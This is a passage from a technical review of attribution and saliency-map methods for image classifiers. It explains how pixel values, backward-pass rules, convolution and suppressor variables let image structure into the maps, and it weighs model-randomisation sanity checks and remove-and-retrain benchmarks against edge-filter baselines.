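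Partial correlation is still worth computing, because a raw correlation with the object's outline is even easier to misread. But when the relevant object also stands out in the image, a map that copies the image and a map that correctly shows how the network uses the object can produce the same three correlations. Telling them apart requires an experiment that changes what the network uses while keeping the photograph the same.

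## Why the mathematics of attribution lets image structure through

Every attribution method combines a model with an image, so the image's structure can appear in the map whether or not the model used it. Some methods multiply their scores by the pixel values. Others pass signals backwards through the network using rules that reconstruct the image or ignore the last layers. Convolution, the basic operation of most image classifiers, preserves outlines even before training. Suppressors can cause a different problem by making a map highlight a region that carries no information about the label, even when the method works as intended.

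### Multiplying by pixel values

The linear model $f(x) = 0.2\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$, whose inputs are two pixels with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), has the same weight for both pixels, so the gradient is 0.2 for each. If one pixel is bright, at 0.9, and the other is dark, at 0.1, gradient times input gives the bright pixel 0.18 and the dark one 0.02.

Now store the same photograph the other way round, with 0 for white and 1 for black. Each pixel becomes $\tilde x = 1 - x$, and the same function becomes

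$$f = 0.4 - 0.2\,\tilde x_1 - 0.2\,\tilde x_2$$

The picture looks the same and the output is still 0.2, but the scores change:

| | Bright pixel | Dark pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black coded as 0: gradient | 0.2 | 0.2 | |
| Black coded as 0: gradient times input | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| White coded as 0: gradient | −0.2 | −0.2 | |
| White coded as 0: gradient times input | −0.02 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

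Heatmaps often show absolute values, and the ranking by absolute value has reversed. Integrated Gradients gives the same numbers if its reference image (the "baseline" $x'$ in its formula) is all zeros, because a linear model has the same slope everywhere. SHAP and occlusion also give these numbers if they replace hidden pixels with zeros. For instance, covering the bright pixel with black lowers the output by 0.18. Rerunning the model on an altered image therefore doesn't remove the problem.

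Defenders of these methods have a good reply: zero used to mean black and now means white. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the photograph's output minus the reference image's output. The reference output is 0 for a black image and 0.4 for a white one, so the sums should be 0.2 and −0.2, as they are. The bright pixel accounts for most of the photograph's difference from black, and the dark pixel accounts for most of its difference from white. Someone who wants to keep the original comparison can still use black as the reference, which now has the code 1. The bright pixel then scores $-0.2 \times (0.1 - 1) = 0.18$ and the dark one 0.02, as before.

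This reply works for Integrated Gradients but not for gradient times input, which always uses zero as its reference, whatever colour zero stands for. Anyone who gives this reply also concedes that the pattern in the heatmap depends on a choice that has nothing to do with the model. Sarpong and Commey say that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want studies to report the reference along with the map.

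Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, showed the effect in a real network. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits on pixels coded from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for the same digits coded from −1 to 0, with the same weights and with first-layer biases that cancel the shift. If $m$ is the shift, $w$ a unit's weights and $b$ its bias, the new bias is $b - w \cdot m$, and

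$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b$$

The two networks therefore give the same output and the same gradient for every digit. Their gradient and guided backpropagation maps were identical. Their maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference differed. Integrated Gradients maps were also identical when the reference was a black image recoded for each network.

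Kindermans and colleagues then shifted every input by a checkerboard pattern and cancelled the shift in the same way. This time none of the references they tried for Integrated Gradients worked, and the checkerboard appeared in the maps although it had no effect on the output. Adding the same checkerboard to the reference would have restored the original map, but an auditor would have to know about the shift to think of that. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) inverted the colour coding of photographs and found that the scores of several methods changed direction.

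A black reference gives almost no credit to black pixels, which can matter in medicine. According to *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), black is strongly associated with melanoma, a skin cancer, so the dark lesion that a doctor would look at first gets almost no credit. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) points out that a reference of any other single colour has the same problem with pixels of that colour. It proposes expected gradients, which averages the scores over many reference images drawn from a dataset.

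Another option is to use a blurred copy of the photograph. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) accumulates slopes along a series of less and less blurred copies instead of fading in from black. This avoids favouring bright pixels, but brings in a different kind of image structure. With a blurred reference, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ in Integrated Gradients is the difference between a pixel and its surroundings. That is very close to the centre-surround difference in the Itti-Koch model. Each common reference makes the factor measure something that a salience model might also measure:

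| Reference image | What the factor measures | Pixels that score zero |
|---|---|---|
| Black | brightness | black ones |
| Average colour | departure from the average colour | average-coloured ones |
| Blurred copy of the photograph | contrast with the surroundings | those that match their surroundings |

The second row also applies to gradient times input when preprocessing subtracts the average colour from each image, because zero then represents that average.

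An extreme case shows how much a map can owe to this factor. Suppose the slopes $g_i$ are pure noise, equally strong on average at every pixel and unrelated to the photograph. The expected size of the score at pixel $i$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|g_i\,(x_i - x'_i)| = |x_i - x'_i| \cdot \mathbb{E}|g|$$

Smoothing the absolute scores to make the map easier to read averages out the noise but leaves the photograph's structure. With a black reference, the result is a faint copy of the photograph.

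### Backward rules that redraw the image

Guided backpropagation doesn't multiply by pixel values, yet its maps often look like line drawings of the photograph. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves why this happens in a network with random weights, one convolutional layer, a ReLU and an output layer.

Let $y$ be a patch of the image and $w_i$ the weights of filter $i$. The filter's unit is active when $w_i \cdot y$ is positive. Let $v_i$ be the weight that connects this unit to the class score. The two methods send the following signals back to the patch:

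$$\text{gradient: } \sum_{i\ \text{active}} v_i\,w_i \qquad\qquad \text{guided backpropagation: } \sum_{i\ \text{active}} \max(v_i, 0)\,w_i$$

Random $v_i$ are negative as often as positive, so the terms in the gradient tend to cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation drops the negative ones, which leaves a positively weighted sum of active filters. These filters have something in common, because a filter is active only if it matches the patch better than it matches the patch's negative. For Gaussian weights with standard deviation $c$, the average over all filters, with inactive ones counted as zero, is

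$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{y}{\|y\|}$$

This is the patch itself, up to a scale factor. For example, suppose a two-pixel patch is (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two are active, and their sum is (2, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. For the patch (0, 1), the active filters are (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and their sum is (0, 2). With many filters, combining the results for all the patches approximately reproduces the whole image. The result is the same whichever class is chosen, provided its output weights are random.

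In the same network, deconvolution produces only noise because it ignores which units were active. If max-pooling is added, deconvolution also redraws the image, though less cleanly. Max-pooling keeps the strongest response in each small window, and signals travel back only to the unit that supplied it, which is nearly always active.

The argument is less rigorous for trained networks. Their first layer mostly detects edges, so patches without edges drop out of the map, leaving something like an edge drawing of the image. Nie and colleagues argue that this filtering is almost the same for every class. Part of their evidence is that the weights into two units of VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, have similar distributions, which suggests the claim is true but doesn't prove it.

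Their experiments are more convincing. For 10,000 photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed far more than those from deconvolution or guided backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network labelled it "busby", a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed substantially, but the other two hardly did.

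### Backward rules that forget the class

Some versions of LRP lose track of the class for another reason. A popular rule passes relevance back through positive contributions only:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+}\,R_j$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with zero. Two related methods, Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, use the same rule. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, noticed that each layer of this calculation multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries. A long product of such matrices, under fairly mild conditions, approaches a matrix of rank 1. Such a matrix turns every input into a multiple of one fixed vector.

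Suppose every layer has two units and divides relevance according to

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{bmatrix}$$

Start with all the relevance on the "cat" unit, or all of it on the "dog" unit, and work backwards:

| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
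| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

The difference shrinks to 30% of its size at every layer. After five layers the maps for the two classes are practically identical, although the starting points had nothing in common. Each layer mixes the two units with positive weights, which can only bring the results closer together. Negative entries can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps the two signals at right angles through any number of layers.

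Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on two standard classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 200 photographs. They passed random relevance values back through each network and measured how closely the resulting vectors lined up. For nearly all the modified backward rules, the cosine similarity reached at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. One LRP setting that gives negative contributions more weight converged less strongly in VGG-16. The basic LRP rule and DeepLIFT, a method that passes back differences from a reference input, did not converge. The converging methods also produced almost the same map for the correct label as for a random one. Randomisation tests, which scramble a network's weights, also reveal this weakness.

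A map that no longer depends on the later layers reflects only the photograph and the early layers, which detect simple features such as edges. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed this because standard test photographs usually contain one kind of object, so a map can highlight the right object even if it doesn't depend on the class.

These results do not invalidate LRP as a whole. The theorem describes an infinite product of layers, and convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each unit connects to only a small area. Practitioners also mix rules, using the basic one for the final, fully connected layers and a positive-weighted one for the convolutional layers. With this mix in VGG-16, changing the class changed how strongly each coarse region scored but not the fine detail within it. The mix did not solve the problem in ResNet-50.

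Later papers are more favourable to LRP. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022) credits LRP with faithful scores for units inside a network. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) mentions recent use of LRP to give highly faithful explanations of transformers, but notes that another common version, LRP-γ, tends towards the positive-only rule. These views are compatible, because "LRP" covers rules that behave very differently. If a study doesn't name its rule, readers can't tell whether the map could depend on the class at all. The basic rule avoids convergence, but in ReLU networks it is essentially gradient times input, so the map again depends directly on the pixel values.

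### Convolution preserves outlines

Convolution slides the same filter over the whole image, so identical patches give identical responses, whatever the filter's weights. Take a row of pixels that runs from dark to light, (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and a filter with the arbitrary weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.4). As it slides along the row, the filter gives 0, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The response changes only where the filter straddles the border between dark and light, and the same would be true of any other filter.

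Most of a random filter's strength also lies in a part that works like an edge filter. A 3-by-3 filter is the sum of an even piece, whose nine weights all equal the filter's average, and a zero-sum piece, whose weights add up to zero. The zero-sum piece gives no response to a flat patch but responds to most patches that contain a border. If the filter's nine weights are independent with mean zero and equal variance, this piece holds on average eight ninths of the total squared weight. The even piece responds to brightness, so a random layer passes on both bright areas and edges. Max-pooling then keeps only the strongest response in each region, and the backward pass sends the signal back to that location.

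Nie and colleagues compared random convolutional networks with random fully connected ones, in which every unit receives the whole image. With guided backpropagation, a convolutional network with 64 filters gave a clearer picture than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units. The image is easier to recover from a convolutional network because each filter covers only a small patch at a time. They estimate that a network using 3-by-3 filters on a colour image needs at most about a thousand of them to get the error below 0.1.

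Not every map picks up outlines in this way. In a random convolutional network, the plain gradient is only noise, as expected when the $v_i$ cancel. Methods that use the strength or pattern of the activations, such as Grad-CAM, LRP and guided backpropagation, are more likely to show image structure. Even in an untrained network, the grids that Grad-CAM adds up reflect the layout of the photograph, though very coarsely.

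In a trained network, an outline in the map may also be correct, since the network processes edges and may rely on them. But Sixt and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this explains all the outlines. They cite a finding that convolutional networks depend more on texture than on shape, so that a cat's silhouette filled with elephant skin gets the label "elephant". The modified backward rules, however, tend to highlight contours. If both hold for the same network, its maps emphasise shape even though the network depends more on texture.

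### Suppressors

The blank sky in the heron photograph, which a network could use to correct for the lighting, was a suppressor. Haufe and colleagues set out the general problem in 2014 with an example that needs only two features. Let $z$ be the thing to predict, either 1 or −1, and let $\eta$ be noise that is independent of $z$:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

Alone, $x_2$ does not help predict $z$, and $x_1$ predicts it only noisily, but together they determine it exactly because $x_1 - x_2 = z$. The best model therefore has weights 1 and −1, and the gradient gives both features the same absolute score.

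If $z = 1$ and $\eta = -3$, then $x_1 = -2$ and $x_2 = -3$, and gradient times input gives them scores of −2 and 3. These scores make the suppressor appear to be the strongest evidence for the correct answer and the only informative feature appear to be evidence against it.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out the scores for a more general version, in which each feature has its own noise and the two noises have correlation $c$. If their standard deviations are $s_1$ and $s_2$, the best linear model has weights in the ratio

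$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{s_1}{s_2}$$

With a correlation of 0.8 and three times as much noise in $x_1$ as in $x_2$, the suppressor gets 2.4 times the weight of the informative feature. Keeping only the top-scoring features would therefore favor the suppressor over the informative feature. The standard forms of SHAP and LIME (a method that fits a simple linear model around one input) also assign importance to the suppressor, as do tests that shuffle or delete a feature and measure the loss in accuracy. Integrated Gradients gives the suppressor a score of $w_2(x_2 - x'_2)$, which is zero only if $x_2$ equals its reference value $x'_2$.

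Some methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues propose scoring each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the two-feature example, the output is $z$, and its covariance with $\eta$ is zero. This works because the covariance is computed over a whole dataset. You can't tell from a single input and the model's weights that $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the same noise.

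The same thing happens in small images. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, 2023) generated images of 8 by 8 pixels with a signal in the upper-left and lower-left corners and a strong distractor in the upper-left and upper-right corners. Linear classifiers learned to subtract the distractor and classified the images almost perfectly. Most attribution methods highlighted the upper-right corner, which contained no signal. LRP and two shuffling methods even attributed more importance to it than to the lower-left corner, which contained the signal without the distractor.

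### Is credit for a suppressor a mistake?

Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, because they believe people read explanations that way. Suppose a blood marker reveals a disease, its normal level differs between men and women, and the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex. A doctor who sees "sex" highlighted may wrongly conclude that one sex is more at risk. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, also call credit for suppressors a false positive. Their method, PatternLocal, extends the covariance remedy to non-linear models, and it reduced such credit on a benchmark of synthetic images.

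The opposing view is that an attribution map should show what the model uses. Sundararajan and colleagues made a version of this an axiom: if an input and its reference differ in only one feature but produce different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score. In the example with features −2 and −3, changing $x_2$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to −2. The axiom therefore requires a non-zero score for $x_2$, which the association rule forbids, so no method can satisfy both.

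A faithful map must credit $x_2$ because the model uses it. Wilming and colleagues accept that such scores can help with debugging, but they object that $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary together in real data, so changing one alone creates inputs the model would never meet. This objection is fair if the map is meant to explain how the model behaves in normal use. It is weaker for security, because an attacker can change one part of an image and leave the rest alone.

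The disagreement matters most when people use maps to look for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. A watermark might be a shortcut, or the network might use it only to work out what the pixels underneath would have looked like. Clark and colleagues point out that in the second case there may be nothing to fix, and that forcing the model to ignore the watermark could make it less accurate. An attribution map doesn't distinguish the two cases. Checking whether the watermark is associated with the label in the training data would help, and it doesn't require access to the model.

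### How large the effects are

These derivations show that image structure and uninformative features can enter a map, but not how much of a typical map comes from them. The effect of pixel values depends on how much the slopes vary. In the two-pixel example, the slopes were equal, so the scores differed only because the pixel values did. If the weights were 0.02 for the bright pixel and 2 for the dark one, gradient times input would give 0.018 and 0.2. Inverting the colours would change the absolute scores to 0.002 and 1.8, but the same pixel would still score higher. A trained network could resemble either case, and its slopes change from one photograph to the next.

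The other results have similar gaps. The proof about guided backpropagation assumes random weights, and its extension to trained networks relies on approximations. The LRP theorem describes the limit of an infinite product of layers, so Sixt and colleagues had to measure how close real networks come to it. The closed formulas for suppressors apply to linear models. Photographs surely contain suppressors, but Wilming and colleagues say their practical effect on explanations is hard to estimate and probably differs between fields. Clark and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained on photographs and found that suppression did not account for the maps they saw.

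The effects can also combine or cancel. A bright sign might score highly because of its pixel values, its edges, its use as a lighting reference or its real association with herons, and some of these contributions may be positive while others are negative. According to Clark and colleagues, no existing theory predicts an attribution method's behavior from the structure of the data and the model. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of each effect in a trained network experimentally.

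## Tests that scramble the model

One way to measure how much of an attribution map comes from the image alone is to keep the image and destroy what the network has learned. If the map stays the same, the learned weights contributed little to it. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two randomisation tests of this kind in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and concluded that some popular methods behave much like edge detectors. Later papers dispute parts of that conclusion, mostly by showing that two maps can agree or disagree for reasons largely unrelated to the attribution method.

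### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers. Adebayo and colleagues mainly used Inception v3, a photograph classifier that they divided into 17 blocks. In the cascading version, they scrambled the blocks one after another, starting with the one nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each step until no trained weights remained. In the independent version, they scrambled one layer at a time and left the rest as trained, to see which layers a map depended on.

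The second test compares the maps of a normally trained network with those of a new network trained on shuffled labels. The new network was trained until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorising the labels, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

They scored the similarity of two maps in four ways. Two were Spearman correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares two pictures window by window on average level, contrast and whether the pixels vary together. The fourth correlates histograms of oriented gradients (HOGs), which summarise the directions of the edges in each part of a map. To calibrate the scores, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

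The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the weights did, but the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps stayed the same in every network, however much of it was random. For a network trained to estimate a child's age from a bone X-ray, the guided backpropagation map was practically indistinguishable from that of a fully random network. This fits the proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly redraws the image.

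Integrated Gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. In a photograph of a junco, a small bird, the outline was still visible after several blocks were randomized, and the absolute values of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. But the correlation between signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Whether these methods pass therefore depends on whether the heatmap distinguishes positive from negative scores. Adebayo and colleagues trace the outline to the multiplication by pixel values. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) agree in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, but warn that the conclusions for images do not carry over directly to text.

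Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Measured by SSIM, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as similar to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

The published examples for the shuffled-label test are mostly handwritten digits. The gradient changed a lot, as did SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of an image. Grad-CAM's maps broke up into disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and Integrated Gradients changed its signs but kept the digit's shape. These results are weaker evidence than those of the weight test, because the digit is the only thing in the picture and even a network that memorised random labels had to use it.

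### The resemblance to an edge detector

Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps for three photographs with the output of an edge detector. The maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to that output by SSIM, and scrambling the model also affected them least. When the researchers blacked out everything in an image except its edges, these methods produced much the same maps as before.

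Edges can appear even in the plain gradient, as in a very small network with one filter, (1, 0.5, −1), a ReLU, and an output that adds up all the responses. If the input is a long row of pixels that jumps from 1 to 3, the filter's response is positive wherever the row is flat and negative at the two positions that straddle the jump. The ReLU sets those two responses to zero. The gradient is then 0.5 at every pixel in the flat stretches, dark or bright, and −0.5, −1, 1 and 1.5 at the four pixels around the jump. This pattern remains because every output weight is 1. In the random networks that Nie and colleagues studied, random output weights made such patterns cancel.

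### When the object is the only thing there

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images can make maps from trained and random networks agree. If a photograph contains one centred object, a random network may respond mostly to that object, and a trained network may rely on it. Correct maps for the two networks would then look alike. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images researchers use to compare the maps.

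They designed three tasks in which the trained network has to use something more specific:

- Half of a set of digit images lose their bottom half, and the network has to say which ones.
- Some digit images contain an added rectangle or circle. One network learns to name the digit and another to identify the shape, both with 99% accuracy.
- Each image joins two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always comes from the first of two groups of classes, so the network must use the espresso and ignore the baboon. It reached about 77% accuracy.

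The comparison covered only the plain gradient and guided backpropagation. The guided backpropagation maps of the trained and random networks differed clearly on all three tasks. For the paired photographs, the random network's map covered both halves, while the trained network's map covered only the espresso.

This overturns the strongest version of the 2018 claim, that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. But it doesn't contradict the original observation about ordinary photographs, which are what most people use these maps on. The evidence is also thin, consisting of example maps without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tested pass on suitable tasks.

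### What survives the scrambling

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began by showing that the scrambling test and a patch-replacement test rank attribution methods differently. They took 1,000 photographs and replaced the 30 patches with the highest attribution scores in each, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy. If a map is faithful, these replacements should lower the classifier's score quickly. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better on this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the scrambling test, guided backpropagation had done worse than all three.

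Part of their explanation is that noise helps a method pass. SSIM depends on how two maps vary together, and a map of pure random noise has no consistent relation to anything, so it gets a nearly perfect score. Gradients in deep networks are noisy. Suppose a map consists of a fixed copy of the image's edges, with variance 1, plus fresh noise with variance $v$ each time someone computes it. The correlation between the maps before and after scrambling is

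$$r = \frac{1}{1+v}$$

With no noise it is 1, a complete failure. With $v = 4$ it is 0.2, which looks like a pass, although neither map contains any information about the model.

The other part is that scrambling from the top leaves much of the network working. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of still water, no classifier built on them can use the water, whether its weights are trained or random, so a faithful map must leave the water blank in both cases. Strong signals also tend to stay strong. Suppose 50 units with activation 10 and 50 with activation 1 all feed a new unit through random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group's exceeds it only about 3% of the time, according to a formula that Binder and colleagues derive.

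Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. Binder and colleagues scrambled a single late layer of one such network, ResNet-34. The LRP map barely changed, which was the right result because the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals.

These arguments seriously weaken the case for ranking methods by how fast their maps change. They are a weaker defense of guided backpropagation. Its maps still looked the same after Adebayo and colleagues had randomized every weight, which features preserved in trained lower layers cannot explain. The patch test may also favor guided backpropagation, because blurring removes much more from a patch full of edges than from a plain patch of sky, which gives any map that highlights edges an advantage. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that such tests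 are imperfect and depend on how the patches are altered. They would keep the scrambling test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all.

### Two repaired versions

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to fix the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. To reduce noise, their "smooth" version averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them. It also scrambles the model from the input upwards, so that the trained lower layers do not survive. As Binder and colleagues would predict, gradient maps became more similar after averaging, while guided backpropagation was hardly affected. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed from 0.38 to 0.34 in VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 in ResNet-18. About nine tenths of the gap remained, which suggests that noise accounts for only a small part of the original differences,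 unless 50 copies were too few to remove it.

The "efficient" version does not compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into a histogram, computes the entropy $\xi$ (a measure of how evenly the scores spread over the bins), and reports the relative increase after all the weights become random:

$$q = \frac{\xi(\text{map, random network}) - \xi(\text{map, trained network})}{\xi(\text{map, trained network})}$$

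The score is based on the idea that a random network should have a more disordered explanation. Guided backpropagation ranks above the gradient and SmoothGrad on this score, the reverse of the 2018 result. But the score is computed from a histogram, which doesn't record locations. If scrambling the model moved a highlight from a heron's bill to a yellow sign without changing the map's values, the score would be zero, even though the map had changed in the way that matters most.

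Hedström and colleagues also evaluated the tests themselves, checking whether each one gives stable results under small disturbances and different results under large ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69, and the repaired versions scored between 0.53 and 0.74. The improvement was not always statistically significant. In some settings, some real attribution methods ranked below random scores by small margins. All the methods changed at least somewhat when the weights did, so all of them pass the yes-or-no check. These results support Binder and colleagues' case against using the test to rank methods, but they also make passing it weaker evidence in a method's favor.

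### How recent papers use the tests

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still run these tests routinely, and several take the criticisms into account. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' findings. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) scrambles layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) scrambles ten randomly chosen layers and separately shuffles the image's pixels.

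The result can still depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) scrambled all the weights of a small transformer for medical images that produces its own attribution map. The old and new maps had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which suggests a clear failure, but their top tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. According to the paper, cosine similarity is unreliable for smooth maps without negative scores. A quick calculation shows that even two unrelated maps have a cosine similarity of about 0.96 if their scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) found a similar conflict for a new variant of LRP when it scrambled the last three layers of VGG-16. SSIM fell to around 0.5, while the Spearman and HOG measures stayed close to 1.

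It also matters how far down the scrambling goes. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases, used 40 photographs of apple plants and reports these Spearman correlations with the original maps:

| Part of the network scrambled | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Classifier and last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

The paper concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails and that low-level image structure determines much of its map. It also tells readers to discount SmoothGrad's good scores for locating diseased spots. This caution is commendable, but Binder and colleagues would expect a faithful map to stay similar in the first two rows. The last row doesn't clearly count for or against SmoothGrad, since its value of 0.26 is low but well above zero.

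Milder changes to the weights support the same conclusion about ranking. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) compared maps from three chest X-ray classifiers before and after fine-tuning, using 2,430 images that all three classified correctly both times. With LayerCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, the highlighted areas overlapped most in InceptionV3 (0.78, against 0.70 for DenseNet201). With Grad-CAM++, another relative, they overlapped more in DenseNet201 (0.69) than in InceptionV3 (0.64). The amount of change in a map is therefore a poor measure of how much the model's reasons changed.

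In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey published a table of pass and fail evidence. It is a convenient summary, but it is tidier than the experiments behind it:

| Method | Adebayo and colleagues | Sarpong and Commey: weights | Sarpong and Commey: labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | changed | pass | pass |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | signs changed, outline stayed | pass | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | no change with random weights, some with shuffled labels | fail | fail |
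| Grad-CAM | changed, though not by SSIM | partial | no entry |
| Deconvolution | no result reported | fail | no entry |
| SHAP, LIME | no result reported | no entry | no entry |

The second row lists passes without noting the sign problem, which matters because so many heatmaps show absolute values. The table also attributes to the 2018 paper a finding that deconvolution fails. The paper's text does not report this, although the theory of Nie and colleagues makes such a failure plausible. Sarpong and Commey do say that results vary with the implementation, network and dataset, and that a map must pass to count as an explanation but passing is not enough.

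### Nine parts edges, one part model

Suppose the attribution map for the heron photograph is the same for a trained network and a fully random one. The map might highlight the bird, and the trained network might really use the bird, but the map can't be used to tell what the network learned, because it would have looked the same without training. Yona and Greenfeld's objection doesn't affect this reasoning, which holds even when the map is correct.

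The reasoning does not work in reverse. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) uses the test to verify that its map depends on the learned weights "rather than acting as an edge detector". A map can do both. Let $E$ be an edge map of the photograph, and let $M$ and $M'$ be the signals from the trained and the scrambled network. Assume that the three are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the attribution map is nine parts edges and one part model signal, the maps before and after scrambling are $9E + M$ and $9E + M'$, and their correlation is

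$$r = \frac{9^2}{9^2 + 1^2} = \frac{81}{82} \approx 0.99$$

This map would fail a test that required a large change. But the yes-or-no version of the test, which is the one that survives the criticisms, requires only that scrambling have an effect. A small drop that recurs across photographs is an effect, so the map passes. If the method also adds fresh noise as strong as the edges, the correlation falls to 81/163, or about 0.50. The map then appears to pass comfortably, even though model signal makes up a smaller share of it than before.

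Something similar may happen with SmoothGrad. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), SmoothGrad passes the 2018 test, but its map for a scrambled network turns into "a noisy edge detector" instead of pure noise.

Comparing the map with the image itself shows the problem more directly. In the example without noise, the attribution map has a correlation of 0.99 with the edge map but only 0.11 with the model signal. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather-forecasting models, includes this kind of control. It compares the trained model's maps with a scrambled model's, then compares each set with the input.

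## Benchmarks that pit attribution methods against edge filters

A high correlation between an attribution map and an edge filter's output shows that the two look alike, but not which is better at finding the pixels that matter. Some benchmarks test this by also scoring baselines that don't use the model, such as edge filters. If a Laplace filter scores as well as Integrated Gradients, the score isn't evidence that Integrated Gradients revealed anything about the model.

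### Two early controls

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019) introduced a test called remove and retrain, or ROAR, in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They ranked the pixels of every image by attribution score and replaced the top fraction with the average colour. They then trained a new network on the altered images, so that the images' unfamiliarity would not distort the result. The new network should do badly if the ranking found the useful pixels. For comparison, they also used two rankings that ignored the model, one random and one from a Sobel edge filter.

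Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat the random ranking. Both combine the maps from many noisy copies of an image, SmoothGrad-Squared by averaging their squares and VarGrad by taking their variance. With 90% of the pixels chosen at random and replaced, a new network still classified about 64% of the photographs in ImageNet (a large labelled collection) correctly, compared with about 77% for intact photographs. Replacing the pixels that the gradient, guided backpropagation or Integrated Gradients ranked highest lowered accuracy less than replacing randomly chosen ones.

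This doesn't prove that the losing maps were unfaithful, because the retrained network is a different network. If the first network recognised herons by the bill and the bills are gone, the second can learn to use the legs. Another problem, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues pointed out in 2022, is that the pattern of replaced pixels can itself reveal the class. A network can still recognise a heron from a heron-shaped patch of grey. This leak penalises maps that trace the object, so it may be one reason some methods did worse than random.

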